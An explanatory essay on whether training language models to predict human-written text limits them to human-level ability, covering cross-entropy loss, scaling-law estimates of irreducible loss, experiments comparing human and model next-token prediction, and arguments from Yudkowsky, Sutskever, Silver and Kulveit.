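# Whether Next-Token Prediction Loss Caps Capability at the Human Level

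## The question and the concepts it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict the next piece of text in documents that people wrote. Developers run a model through web pages, books, news and computer code, up to trillions of words, and keep adjusting it to improve its predictions. Researchers disagree about how capable this training can make a model. It may become about as good as the people who wrote the text and no better, since it has only their work to learn from. Or predicting people very well may require so much knowledge of them, and of the world they write about, that the model becomes more capable than any of those writers.

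### Predicting text and producing it

Software first splits text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. In next-token prediction, the model takes the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. During training, the correct answer is the token that actually comes next in the document. The training algorithm shifts the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) slightly in the direction that would have given that token a higher probability. Developers choose and filter the documents, but the procedure itself doesn't mark any sentence as true or well argued.

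A base model has had only this training. It continues text, so it may follow a question with three more questions instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common on the web. To get an assistant, developers train the base model further, usually on examples of good answers (instruction tuning) and then by reinforcement learning. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as learning to achieve a goal by trial and error. The model makes its own attempts, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can fit the reward function to people's ratings of some answers, after which the scoring is automatic. The score can also come from a check that needs no human rater. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by humans and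 then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system.

Most assistants that the public uses have had some reinforcement learning, so a superhuman score from one of them does not by itself show that predicting human text produced the ability. The question about purely predictive models still seems to matter, because reinforcement learning starts from what the base model can already do, and some forecasts of AI extrapolate the prediction stage alone. One reviewer of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the question academic, roughly because these assistants have also had reinforcement learning.

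To produce text, software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. The temperature, T, reshapes the probabilities before each draw. The software raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to one. Suppose a model puts 70% on "yes" and 30% on "no". At T = 1 the output is "yes" 70% of the time, at T = 0.5 it is "yes" about 84% of the time, and as T approaches zero that share approaches 100%. The model's parameters and its predictions before the reshaping are the same in all three cases.

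### The loss and its floor

Researchers score a model's predictions with the next-token prediction loss, also called cross-entropy loss. If the model gave probability q to the token that came next, the surprise of that token is −log q, and the loss is the average surprise across tokens. Base-2 logarithms give the surprise in bits, so a token given probability 1/2 has a surprise of one bit, a token given probability 1/4 has two bits, and a token given probability 1 has zero. Natural logarithms give the surprise in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

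The loss splits exactly into two parts:

loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

Here p is the true frequency of each possible next token in a given context, and q is the probability the model assigns to it. H(p) = −Σ p log p is the entropy of the text, the surprise that remains for a predictor that has every frequency exactly right. KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra surprise caused by q differing from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p for every token.

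If people continue a context with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, the entropy is about 0.88 bits. A model that puts 50% on each has a loss of exactly 1 bit, so the divergence is about 0.12 bits, which is the most that training can remove. Once the model puts 70% on "yes" and 30% on "no", its loss is about 0.88 bits and cannot go lower.

Now suppose that "yes" is the correct answer and that the 30% are mistaken. A model that puts 90% on "yes" is closer to the truth than the people are, but its loss is about 1.10 bits, worse than the 50/50 model's. The loss rewards an accurate estimate of how often people go wrong, which is a different thing from rewarding correct answers. (The model with the perfect 70/30 prediction can still give the correct answer every time, if someone turns its temperature down.)

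The entropy depends on the text and on how much of it the predictor sees. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that the entropy is strictly a property of the data and that seeing more context never increases it. If an earlier page reveals that the speaker is a contrarian who nearly always answers "no", the 70/30 split no longer applies and most of the 0.88 bits disappear. The entropy that remains given the whole context is the lowest loss any predictor can achieve. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that even an omniscient predictor has a loss above zero, because the preceding text does not fully determine what comes next.

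The loss has a floor set by the entropy of human text, which describes how variable that text is. How well people can predict the text is a separate quantity that has to be measured, so the formula does not support the conclusion that the floor is the human level.

### The scaling law

Nobody can compute the entropy of human writing directly, because nobody has the true frequencies. Researchers estimate it instead by training many models of different sizes and looking at where the losses seem to level off. The best-known attempt comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to the results:

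L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become. Hoffmann and colleagues say it should correspond to the entropy of natural text. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, because even a perfectly trained network of N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the loss added by finite training, because the model trains on only a sample of text and for a limited number of steps. A, B, E, α and β are constants estimated by the fit. Together, A/N^α and B/D^β make up the reducible loss, which corresponds to the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

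The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with the loss in nats per token. With an exponent near 0.34, multiplying the number of parameters by ten cuts the parameter penalty by a little over half. The two penalties shrink separately, so enlarging the model without adding data soon brings almost no improvement, because the data penalty stays the same. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) stresses that enlarging both does not lower the floor, E.

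Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-estimated E in *Chinchilla Scaling* by reconstructing 240 of the data points from a published figure and repeating the fit. They got E = 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, which puts the original 1.69 well outside the plausible range. The original fitting software had stopped too early, as the first team confirmed. The correction changes the estimated reducible loss of Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The original formula, with the unrounded constants, gives a reducible loss of about 0.23 nats, while the refitted formula gives about 0.16. The refit therefore lowers the estimate of Chinchilla's distance from perfect prediction by roughly a third.

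Treating E as the entropy of text also assumes that a transformer (the network design that nearly all language models use) could match the data exactly, given unlimited data and size. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) state this assumption openly in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. If it is false, part of E comes from the architecture, and a better design could go below it. The shape of the curve is also uncertain. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original data well but predicts less accurately as the gap in computing power between the fitted models and the predicted ones grows. *Skaling* (2026) uses a different formula and gets lower errors in most of its comparisons. Different curves through the same points can level off at different heights, so E is best read as an estimate that depends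 on the method.

A small reducible loss also doesn't necessarily mean that little is left to learn. Henighan and colleagues trained models to generate images and then fine-tuned them to classify images. Classification kept improving with model size even after the generative loss had nearly flattened out, and they concluded that the last few bits of loss may contain a lot of meaning. This result may not carry over from images to text, but it is a reason to check how a hundredth of a nat affects capability before treating it as negligible.

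### The two positions

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued against a cap in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to that token, including the thoughts and feelings of the people who write. He argued that a model with that understanding could extrapolate. If asked what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, it may give a good answer even if no such person exists. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said the data of regular people. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". His view may have changed since then. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he has since founded a company to explore approaches beyond large language models.

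David Silver, who played a central part in developing DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero, holds the opposing view. He and Richard Sutton grant that imitating humans reproduces many human abilities to a competent level. But they think imitation alone "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important topics, because new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs go beyond what people have written down. They expect superhuman AI to come from systems that learn by acting and observing the results.

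These positions are closer than the slogans suggest once their qualifiers are included. A model could surpass the people who wrote its training text "to a pretty decent degree" in some kinds of work and still fail to produce new science, in which case both sides would be partly right. A yes-or-no answer about whether there is a cap is therefore of little use until someone specifies which humans and which task.

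### Where a cap could lie

The imitation ceiling is the limit that human-written data supposedly places on a model trained to predict it. This limit could lie in the objective, the learner or the output, and people who argue about it often have different possibilities in mind.

A cap in the objective would mean that the loss stops rewarding improvement once a model is as able as a human. Yudkowsky argues that there is no such cap, because predicting what someone will write can be harder than writing it. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives the example of training text that includes games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. A model that could play at Stockfish's level would predict those moves better and so have a lower loss, even if a person had posted the games. Anyone defending a cap in the objective would have to show that a predictor with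 merely human abilities already achieves a loss equal to the entropy of the text. That defence would fail if people predict text much worse than some existing model does.

All of this is compatible with a cap in the learner. The objective may reward an ability that no actual training run reaches, because the network is too small or of the wrong design, or because the text runs out. The same essay concedes that the architecture may be unable to hold a good chess engine, and claims only that human authorship of the text does not rule one out. Commenters under Yudkowsky's essay similarly noted that you can infer little about the loss a particular system will reach from the lowest possible loss. The two penalty terms in the scaling law give the size of this shortfall, but they do not show which abilities are missing. Nor can those abilities be identified from the label "next-token predictor".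 Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that the label describes the process that shaped the network, and that what the network computes has to be investigated.

A model's output can understate its ability. Training rewards the likeliest human continuation, mistakes included, so a model that predicts well will continue a weak student's essay with more weak writing. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who guesses which errors her character would make and performs them, without being that error-prone herself. The scaling law has no term for this gap between ability and output. The same base model, with the same loss, can score differently on a test depending on the prompt and the temperature, and reinforcement learning can change its answers further. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability until someone has tried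 other ways to elicit it.

It makes sense to judge these questions in order, because the learner may fall short even if the objective keeps rewarding improvement, and a capable learner's output may still be limited. Forecasts that date advanced AI by its training compute depend on all three answers. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, and the scaling law predicts the loss from N and D. To get from that loss to a date, a forecaster has to assume how loss relates to ability. The research group Epoch AI does this in its Direct Approach, which treats the reducible loss as a measure of how hard it is to tell a model's text from a human's. If the cap lies in the learner, more parameters and data can raise it, at least while there is more text to train on. If it lies in the objective, more parameters and data bring the model's output closer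 to human text but add no ability beyond that.

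## Comparing models with human predictors and human authors

Someone who says that a model trained on prediction will stop at the human level, or has already passed it, could have any of four levels in mind:

- the loss a person reaches when guessing the next word of a text that someone else wrote
- the competence of the average author of the training text at some task, such as diagnosing an illness
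- the competence of the best author at that task
- the competence of all the authors together, counting everything that any of them knows or can do

A human predictor's score is in the same units as a model's loss, while the average author, the best author and all the authors together are standards for how well someone does a job. Those three standards can be far apart. Suppose an exam has one part on medicine, one on contract law and one on chess endings. The average author fails every part. The best doctor among the authors passes the medical part and fails the rest, but for every question there is some author who knows the answer. A model that scores 90% on each part beats every individual author overall, but may still have no knowledge beyond what the authors have together.

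The claim that a model can't exceed its authors could be false of individual authors but true of the collective. Silver and Sutton's argument about new theorems concerns the collective. A forecast that AI will do the work of ordinary professionals requires much less than exceeding the collective. The evidence has to match the claim. An exam whose answer key people wrote can show that a model beats the average author or the best one, but it can't show that the model has passed the collective, because somebody already knew the answers.

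### Guessing letters and betting on them

Measurements of how well people predict text go back to Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). To estimate the entropy of English, Shannon showed a person the beginning of an unfamiliar passage, written with only 26 letters and the space, and had them guess the next letter. The person kept guessing until they were right, then moved on to the following letter. In the main experiment, the passages came from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and the guesser could consult a dictionary and tables of letter frequencies. With the previous 100 letters in view, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

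The number of guesses doesn't show how confident the guesser was. Someone whose first guess is right 80 times in 100 may have felt 80% sure every time, or may have been certain about most letters and torn about the rest, in which case their loss would be lower. Shannon therefore gave a range for the entropy, from 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter. The upper figure is roughly the loss of a predictor who takes the guesser's ranking and always puts 80% on the first choice, 7% on the second, and so on. He proved the lower figure only for a guesser who ranks the letters perfectly, but rough calculations persuaded him that it also held for imperfect rankings.

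Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, got at the missing confidence by having people bet. A player divides their capital among the 27 symbols, and the stake on the correct one pays 27 for 1. If half the money was on the right letter, the capital grows by a factor of 13.5. The growth of the capital gives the loss directly:

loss = log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ Sₙ

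Here Sₙ is the capital after n letters, starting from 1. Someone who spreads the money evenly never gains anything and has a loss of log₂ 27, about 4.75 bits. Someone who always has half the money on the right letter has a loss of exactly 1 bit.

Twelve people bet on 75 characters from the same Jefferson biography, with losses from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character. Two others bet on 220 characters from a psychology book, with losses of 1.26 and 1.30. *The Puzzling Entropy Rate of Human Languages* (Dębowski, 2018) reports that Cover and King got an estimate of 1.25 bits by combining the twelve people's bets. That is slightly lower than the best individual loss among the twelve, so human-level loss depends on whether it is measured for one person or a group.

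Betting introduces its own bias because, as Mahoney points out in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, people tend to give unlikely events too much probability, as they do when they buy lottery tickets. Players therefore bet too little on the likely letters, and their measured loss is higher than their knowledge of English would justify. The method is also exhausting. When Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) tried it with online workers in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, most of the workers gave up before the end.

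Ren and colleagues returned to plain guessing and collected 172,954 predictions from 683 people on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. They found that a hundred samples per context length, the number used in the 1951 experiment, leave a wide margin of error and tend to make the estimate too low. Their estimate was about 1.41 bits per character with all participants included and 1.22 with only the thousand best sessions, though selecting those sessions may also have selected easy sentences and lucky guesses. They compared this with 1.08 bits for Transformer-XL, a neural network of that time. The comparison suggests that machines had become better predictors than people, but it doesn't prove it, because the network predicted different text, from Wikipedia, and could use several hundred characters of context.

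### People and models on the same web text

In a fair comparison, people and models predict the same text in the same units. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes two such experiments, run at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, using web pages from the OpenWebText collection.

In the first experiment, 60 people read random passages and named the token they thought most likely to come next, seeing the right answer after each guess. They were right 29% of the time over 18,530 guesses. This is far below the 80% for letters because the rest of a half-finished word is easy to guess, while a token is often a whole word. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, got 56% on the same data. Even GPT-Neo-125M, with only 125 million parameters, beat every participant. Practice didn't seem to help much. The seven people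 who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

Part of the gap comes from the tokens. People don't know how the tokenizer splits rare words, and when Shlegeris and colleagues kept only tokens that were complete words, the gap shrank considerably. But this filter also removes many of the rare names that models can predict and people can't, so they couldn't tell how much of the change came from the tokens being easier. To check whether the models had memorised the test pages, they also compared accuracy on text inside and outside the GPT-Neo models' training data, and found it nearly identical.

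Naming the most likely token is still different from the training task, which is to assign a probability to every possible token. People can't write down 50,000 probabilities for each token in a passage, so the second experiment had to infer them. Each of 54 players saw a passage and two candidates for the next token, the real one and one generated by GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. The player then rated how likely the first candidate was to be the real one, choosing from eleven settings between 1% and 99%. An answer of 80% means that the player considers the first token four times as likely as the second.

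Ratios like these can be turned into a probability because all the probabilities must sum to one. If there were only three possible tokens, and a player thought each of the two wrong ones half as likely as the right one, the right one would have a probability of 1/(1 + ½ + ½), or 50%. With 50,000 tokens, the same sum would take 50,000 questions. Shlegeris and colleagues instead asked about a handful of plausible alternatives generated by GPT-2 small, and weighted each answer to correct for how often that model generates such a token.

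This creates a new problem, since a player may look for signs of machine writing instead of asking which token fits. A player who believed that GPT-2 small writes exactly like people should answer 50% every time, whatever they knew about the subject. The scoring rule corrected for this, so players who understood it would do best by reporting their honest ratio, but some players found the rule hard to understand.

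This method can either understate or overstate the human loss. With about ten rivals per passage, it tends to miss the rare answers that would raise the loss most, so it understates the loss of any predictor, human or machine. In tests on models, the understatement was up to half a bit. However, the eleven settings are coarse, and the method overstates the loss of people who know the language but are bad at putting numbers on their confidence. Shlegeris and colleagues concluded that people did worse than GPT-2 small, but said they had no good way to measure the human loss precisely. The guessing game also favored the models, and it is stronger evidence because it needs no probabilities.

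Their result contradicts an often-cited figure from a 2020 presentation by Steve Omohundro, in which humans had a perplexity of about 12 and GPT-3 had 20.5. Perplexity is 2 raised to the loss in bits, so lower is better. The human figure came from an older study whose participants rated how human various sentences looked and didn't predict any words. The researchers fitted a curve relating the ratings of several weak models to their perplexity and extended it far beyond the data. In effect, they estimated how low a model's perplexity would have to be for its sentences to pass for those of human authors, but people cited this estimate as a measure of how well humans predict words.

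### Why models predict better than readers

Psychologists of reading reached a similar conclusion by studying reading times. People read predictable words faster, so researchers use a model's probabilities to explain how long readers spend on each word. For years, models that predicted text better also explained reading times better, but from about 2022 the relationship reversed. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, argue that newer models assign high probabilities to words that surprise an ordinary reader, which makes them worse at modeling human prediction.

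Researchers give two main reasons why language models predict words better than people do. The first is long-term memory combined with breadth of knowledge. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. A model can also retain a passage after a few exposures, so it will predict "Tupelo" in a sentence about Elvis Presley's birthplace, where many readers would only expect the name of a city. The second reason is short-term memory. A transformer has direct access to every earlier word in its context, which can run to tens of thousands of words or more. When a passage repeats itself, models give the repeated words a probability close to one, far higher than people do.

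Oh and Linzen call the evidence for these causes preliminary, and much of it is correlational. For instance, larger models underestimate readers' surprise at proper names more than smaller models do. Reading times are also an indirect measure of prediction. But participants in these studies don't have to name a token or set odds, so awkward tokens and confusing scoring rules can't explain the result. Oh and Linzen propose training models on less text and weakening their memory to make their predictions more like those of human readers.

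### What passing the guessers shows

When people still predicted text better than programs did, some researchers thought that a machine matching human performance would show understanding or even intelligence. Kontoyiannis (1996), in *The Complexity and Entropy of Literary Styles*, put the best human estimates at 1.25 to 1.35 bits per character and the best programs at about 1.46. He quoted Thomas Cover's view that once a computer compresses text as well as the best human, which is equivalent to predicting it as well, "we should say that the machine understands the text". Mahoney went further and treated predicting text as well as a human as equivalent to solving artificial intelligence.

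Models then passed that mark while still far below people at most work. Shlegeris and colleagues note that people write more coherently than GPT-2, which they attribute to writing and next-token prediction being very different tasks. Writing coherently only requires finding one reasonable continuation, while predicting well requires weighing all the plausible ones, down to details no reader would care about, such as which of two equally good phrasings this writer prefers. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model could beat people at prediction and still be poor at planning, and that models' advantage may partly reflect how much general knowledge they store.

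Beating human guessers therefore doesn't show that a model can exceed human authors at anything else. It doesn't show that a cap exists either, since nothing in training keeps the loss from falling below the guessers' level, and larger models went well below it. It does refute any argument for a cap in the objective that assumes human predictors already reach the entropy, since even small models have a lower loss than people on the same text. A defender of such a cap could still say that people fall short only in memory and knowledge, and that a person with a model's memory would predict perfectly. The guessing experiments can't test this claim.

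### Matching the authors

The other possible human benchmark is a loss near E, the irreducible loss, which relates to human authors rather than human predictors. If E is the entropy of the text, a model whose loss equals E gives each continuation the probability with which authors write it. But the authors didn't have to predict their text. A woman writing to her sister knows what she is about to say, while a stranger trying to guess her next word has only the words so far.

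Suppose that in some context half of all writers put "Tuesday" next and half put "Wednesday", so the entropy is 1 bit. Anyone who writes "Tuesday" has produced a perfectly human continuation. But if the same person had to predict what other writers put, and guessed 90% "Tuesday" and 10% "Wednesday", their loss would be about 1.74 bits, which is mediocre. Conversely, a model can have a lower loss than any person and still produce text that reads wrong, because it hasn't matched the writers' frequencies closely enough.

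A model whose loss reached E would match whichever authors the context points to, whether they are researchers or teenagers on a forum. The Direct Approach uses loss near E in this sense, as a standard for resembling the whole range of authors, not for matching the competence of the average or best author.

A model can also have an overall loss close to E and still predict some authors' writing poorly. If one token in a thousand comes from research mathematics, and the model's loss on those tokens is one bit above their entropy, the overall loss rises by only 0.001 bits. A model could therefore be very near E on web text as a whole but far from matching the best mathematicians. Detecting that gap requires measuring the loss on expert text separately or giving the model an expert's work to do.

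## What predicting human text perfectly would require

The guessing experiments can't rule out that people predict worse than models only because they remember and know less. This can be tested by looking for text that would still surprise a person who remembered everything people know, but that a more able predictor could foresee. If the training data contain such text, the loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky's April 2023 post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives a set of examples.

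### Text that records more than its authors knew

*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* rejects the idea of a cap, but first reconstructs a reasonable argument for it. The argument is that people wrote all the text, so a model that simulated people perfectly would predict all of it without needing any knowledge or skill that people lack. For example, nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it isn't in the training text and the loss can't reward a model for knowing it.

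But people also write down things they found out by looking. Suppose a chemist tries a new reaction and reports a yield of 43%. Before the experiment, she thought every whole number from 20 to 60 was equally likely. A perfect simulation of her, stopped just before she reads the instrument, gives 43 a probability of 1/41, or about 5.4 bits of surprise. A predictor with a better theory of the reaction might narrow the range to eight equally likely numbers, reducing the surprise to 3 bits. The better theory gives a lower loss even though the chemist didn't have it. A commenter on the same essay noted that if people could predict results sections, they wouldn't have needed to run the experiments. The essay suggests imagining that the entire universe wrote the text, and that "humans are just the bits of the universe that touch the keyboard".

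AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* credits Yudkowsky and Nate Soares with a medical version, in which doctors write up cases of a new disease they don't understand. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. The doctors only have to record what happened, but a predictor has to predict the fever before it appears in the text. Association helps, because "cough" and "fever" often appear together, but to keep getting more accurate, the predictor eventually needs something like a theory of the disease.

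Others had made the general point before Yudkowsky. In *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus argued that the upper limit on what a model can learn from a dataset is the structure of the world that all the texts together imply, not the ability of the most capable author, though janus added that extracting that structure may be hard. In an interview with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever called text "a projection of the world". Yudkowsky paraphrased this as the text being a shadow of the process that produced it.

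Two of Yudkowsky's other cases involve the people who write the text. People make mistakes, and a predictor has to anticipate them. Suppose a pupil writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. A predictor that can only add fractions correctly will predict 5/6 and get a high loss. To predict 2/5, it has to work out from the pupil's earlier answers that this pupil adds the numerators together and the denominators together, and then apply that wrong rule to the next sum. When the next document is a textbook, it has to apply the right rule again, so it needs both rules, while the pupil needed only one.

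The AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that this works for systematic errors but not for random ones. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to reproduce the process that caused it. Predicting a random slip is more like predicting lottery numbers, and a system with limited resources would waste them by trying.

A mathematician may spend a week on failed attempts before finding the function that makes a proof work, and then write "consider the function f(x) =" without mentioning those attempts. A model has to assign probabilities to what comes next after a fixed amount of computation, which Yudkowsky put at about 200 serial steps for GPT-4. A model that could find the function in that time would have a lower loss than the mathematician would have had at the start of the week. Perfect prediction would require this, but the limit on computation is also a reason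 to expect that actual models won't achieve it.

### A product and its two primes

Yudkowsky's clearest example is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Suppose each prime has 512 bits, or about 154 digits. A person can produce a line by having a computer pick two such primes at random, multiply them, and print the product before the primes. To predict the line, a model has to factor the product to get the first prime. Encryption systems such as RSA rely on this being extremely hard.

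About one in 355 512-bit numbers is prime, so there are roughly 2⁵⁰² primes of that length. A predictor that can't factor can do little better than spread its probability over all of them, so its loss on the correct first prime is about 500 bits. A predictor that can factor has a loss of at most about one bit, since it only has to guess which of the two primes comes first. Once the first prime is known, the second can be found by division.

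If the page lists the primes before the product, the difficulty disappears. Nobody can foresee two randomly chosen primes, so each costs every predictor about 500 bits, and then the product follows by multiplication. The approximate loss for a whole line is:

| Predictor | Product first | Primes first |
|---|---|---|
| Can multiply and factor | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Can multiply but not factor | 1,500 bits | 1,000 bits |

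Both orders have the same entropy, but they differ in how much ability a predictor needs to bring its loss down to that entropy. A person with a perfect memory who can't factor would still have a loss of 1,500 bits, so human predictors lack more than memory.

Yudkowsky gives a similar example with hashes. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. A person can hash a sentence in an instant and post the hash followed by the sentence. To predict the sentence from the hash, a predictor would have to break the function or try likely sentences until one fits. One commenter reported that this example changed the minds of skilled Google engineers who had been sure that networks trained on the internet must stop at human-level intelligence.

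The 500 bits are another reason not to equate E, the irreducible loss, with the entropy of text. They are reducible in principle, but if no model researchers train can factor such numbers, they remain in every measured loss, and the fitted value of E includes them as if they were randomness.

Real randomness is different, because no amount of ability removes it. Yudkowsky imagines someone making up nonsense words, and a mind that knows the speaker well enough to give the last word a 20% chance in advance. Knowing the speaker this well would lower the loss if the speaker's history narrowed down the choice. If the word came from noise in the speaker's brain that left no trace in the text, even an unlimited mind couldn't predict it that well. Kulveit thought the example more confusing than helpful, because a mind that could make this prediction would be far beyond any real system.

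### When the text gives the outcome first

In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Tom Shlomi argued that the order of information in a text matters well beyond lists of primes. If a text always gave causes before effects, a predictor would only have to do what the original process did, and it wouldn't end up doing better than it. But texts often describe an outcome before the events that led to it, as in Shlomi's example of a chess record that names the winner above the moves.

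Suppose that in some position, people playing White choose a safe move 80% of the time and win half of those games. They choose a risky move 20% of the time and win 90% of those games. Among the games that White won, the share with the risky move is:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 31%

When the text already shows that White won, a predictor should therefore raise the probability of the risky move from 20% to 31%. Getting this right requires an accurate estimate of how much the move improves White's chances, which the players apparently lack, since they usually avoid the move. But the predictor should still put 69% on the weaker move, because most winners played it.

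Shlomi thought that a good enough predictor, told in the prompt that White wins, could play at a superhuman level. Another commenter, titotal, doubted this, arguing that a model trained only on human games would predict what someone like Magnus Carlsen would do, and would lose badly to Stockfish. The numbers above partly support both views. The objective rewards some chess knowledge that the players lack, but only as much as it takes to predict how games between such players go. A move that no human would consider gets almost no probability, even if it wins by force.

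The loss rewards only those superhuman abilities that help to predict something in the text, such as the result of an experiment or the move of a chess engine. Someone who claims that the loss rewards a particular ability should be able to say which text it would make easier to predict.

### Why predicting can take more than producing

The list of primes shows that being able to produce text doesn't guarantee being able to predict it. *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns et al., 1994) studies this gap more generally, distinguishing two kinds of program that a learner could derive from a set of examples. A generator produces new examples with the right frequencies, and an evaluator computes the probability of any given example. The paper describes a case in which a learner can efficiently find a good generator, but finding a good evaluator is computationally infeasible.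 This case refutes the general rule that whoever can produce something can also say how likely it is, but it doesn't show how much human writing is like that.

A perfect next-token predictor can both evaluate and generate text. Multiplying its probabilities for each token in turn gives the probability of the whole text, and drawing tokens from those probabilities generates new text. But a generator doesn't have to be able to predict the text it produces. Whoever wrote the list of products and their prime factors knew the primes before writing each product, so they didn't have to factor it. A language model writing the same list one token at a time has no record of its random choices except the text so far, so after writing a random product it would have to factor it like any other reader.

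Yudkowsky remarked that it generally takes more intelligence to predict a particular text than to generate a realistic one. This is true when the writer is free to choose the whole text. But Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that completing a given text so that it looks human is harder than predicting it. If the text gives a product of primes and a judge checks the factors that follow, the system has to factor the product whether the task is called prediction or generation.

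Producing a sequence can be easier than predicting it, even when the arithmetic is simple. Suppose someone has two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. After each flip, they switch coins with 10% probability. They read out the results but don't say which coin they are using. To produce the sequence, they only need to remember which coin they are holding, which is one bit of information.

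A listener who wants to predict the next flip has to keep track of b, the probability that the next flip uses the heads-heavy coin. The probability of heads is then 0.1 + 0.8b. If the result is heads, the listener updates b in two steps, using Bayes' rule for the flip and then allowing for a switch:

b′ = 0.9b / (0.1 + 0.8b)

new b = 0.1 + 0.8b′

If the result is tails, the first step becomes b′ = 0.1b / (0.9 − 0.8b). Starting from b = 50%, one head raises b to 82% and a second raises it to 88%. A tail then lowers it to 46%, but a tail after only one head would have lowered it to 37%. The last result alone therefore isn't enough to predict the next one. As the record gets longer, the listener's probability can take more and more values, while the person with the coins still needs only one bit.

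Someone who can see the coin before each flip has an average loss of about 0.47 bits. The listener can't get below 0.68 bits, because even if they knew which coin produced the last result, it might have been switched before the next flip. Better mathematics can bring the listener closer to the lowest loss that the record allows, but not down to 0.47 bits.

Transformers can learn to keep track of probabilities like b. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tested this with an artificial source called Mess3, which switches between three hidden states. An ideal predictor's belief consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible histories form a fractal. In transformers trained only on Mess3's output, the paper found a two-dimensional projection of the residual stream, the set of numbers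 that a transformer updates from layer to layer, that closely resembled the predicted fractal. A closer resemblance was associated with a lower loss.

The Mess3 experiment is good evidence that next-token training can produce an internal estimate of something that never appears in the text. But the researchers knew the hidden states and could calculate the ideal beliefs, which nobody can do for the web. Tracking a probability also takes more memory than tracking a coin, but not obviously more intelligence. The coin and Mess3 examples support the claim that predictors need machinery that producers don't. The stronger claim, that predictors sometimes need more ability than any person has, depends on cases like factoring.

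Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes a more everyday example from Anthropic's research on how its language model, Claude, predicts where a line of text will break. A writer whose software wraps the lines never has to think about their length, but Claude has to track how many characters the current line already has and compare that with the usual line length. It represents these quantities as positions on twisted curves in a six-dimensional space.

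### Kulveit's objection

Yudkowsky also concluded from his examples that the task GPT models are trained on is "harder than being an actual human", and that it would therefore be surprising if they ended up thinking the way humans do. Kulveit agreed that predicting internet text doesn't limit a model to human-level intelligence, but he thought this bolder conclusion was wrong.

Kulveit objected partly that the comparison treats human brains as if they had an easier job, when brains also learn by predicting what the senses will deliver next. He argued that, with unlimited resources, this task is about as general and difficult as predicting the internet, because either would require understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood. A friend of his analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider that led to the paper on detecting the Higgs particle. That work requires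 a human brain to have a predictive model of what a complex arrangement of detectors and computers reports about huge numbers of particle collisions. Alexander makes a similar comparison with a simpler example, in which a child learns addition partly because it correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is".

Kulveit also called the comparison a type error, because predicting text is a task that a system can do well or badly, and being a human is not a task in that sense. The comparison makes more sense if each side has a required level of performance, but then the answer depends on the levels. Predicting internet text almost perfectly is obviously harder than predicting visual input well enough to live a normal life. If the required level for text is what GPT-4 achieved, neither task is clearly harder, since people would fail at GPT-4's task and GPT-4 would fail at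 theirs.

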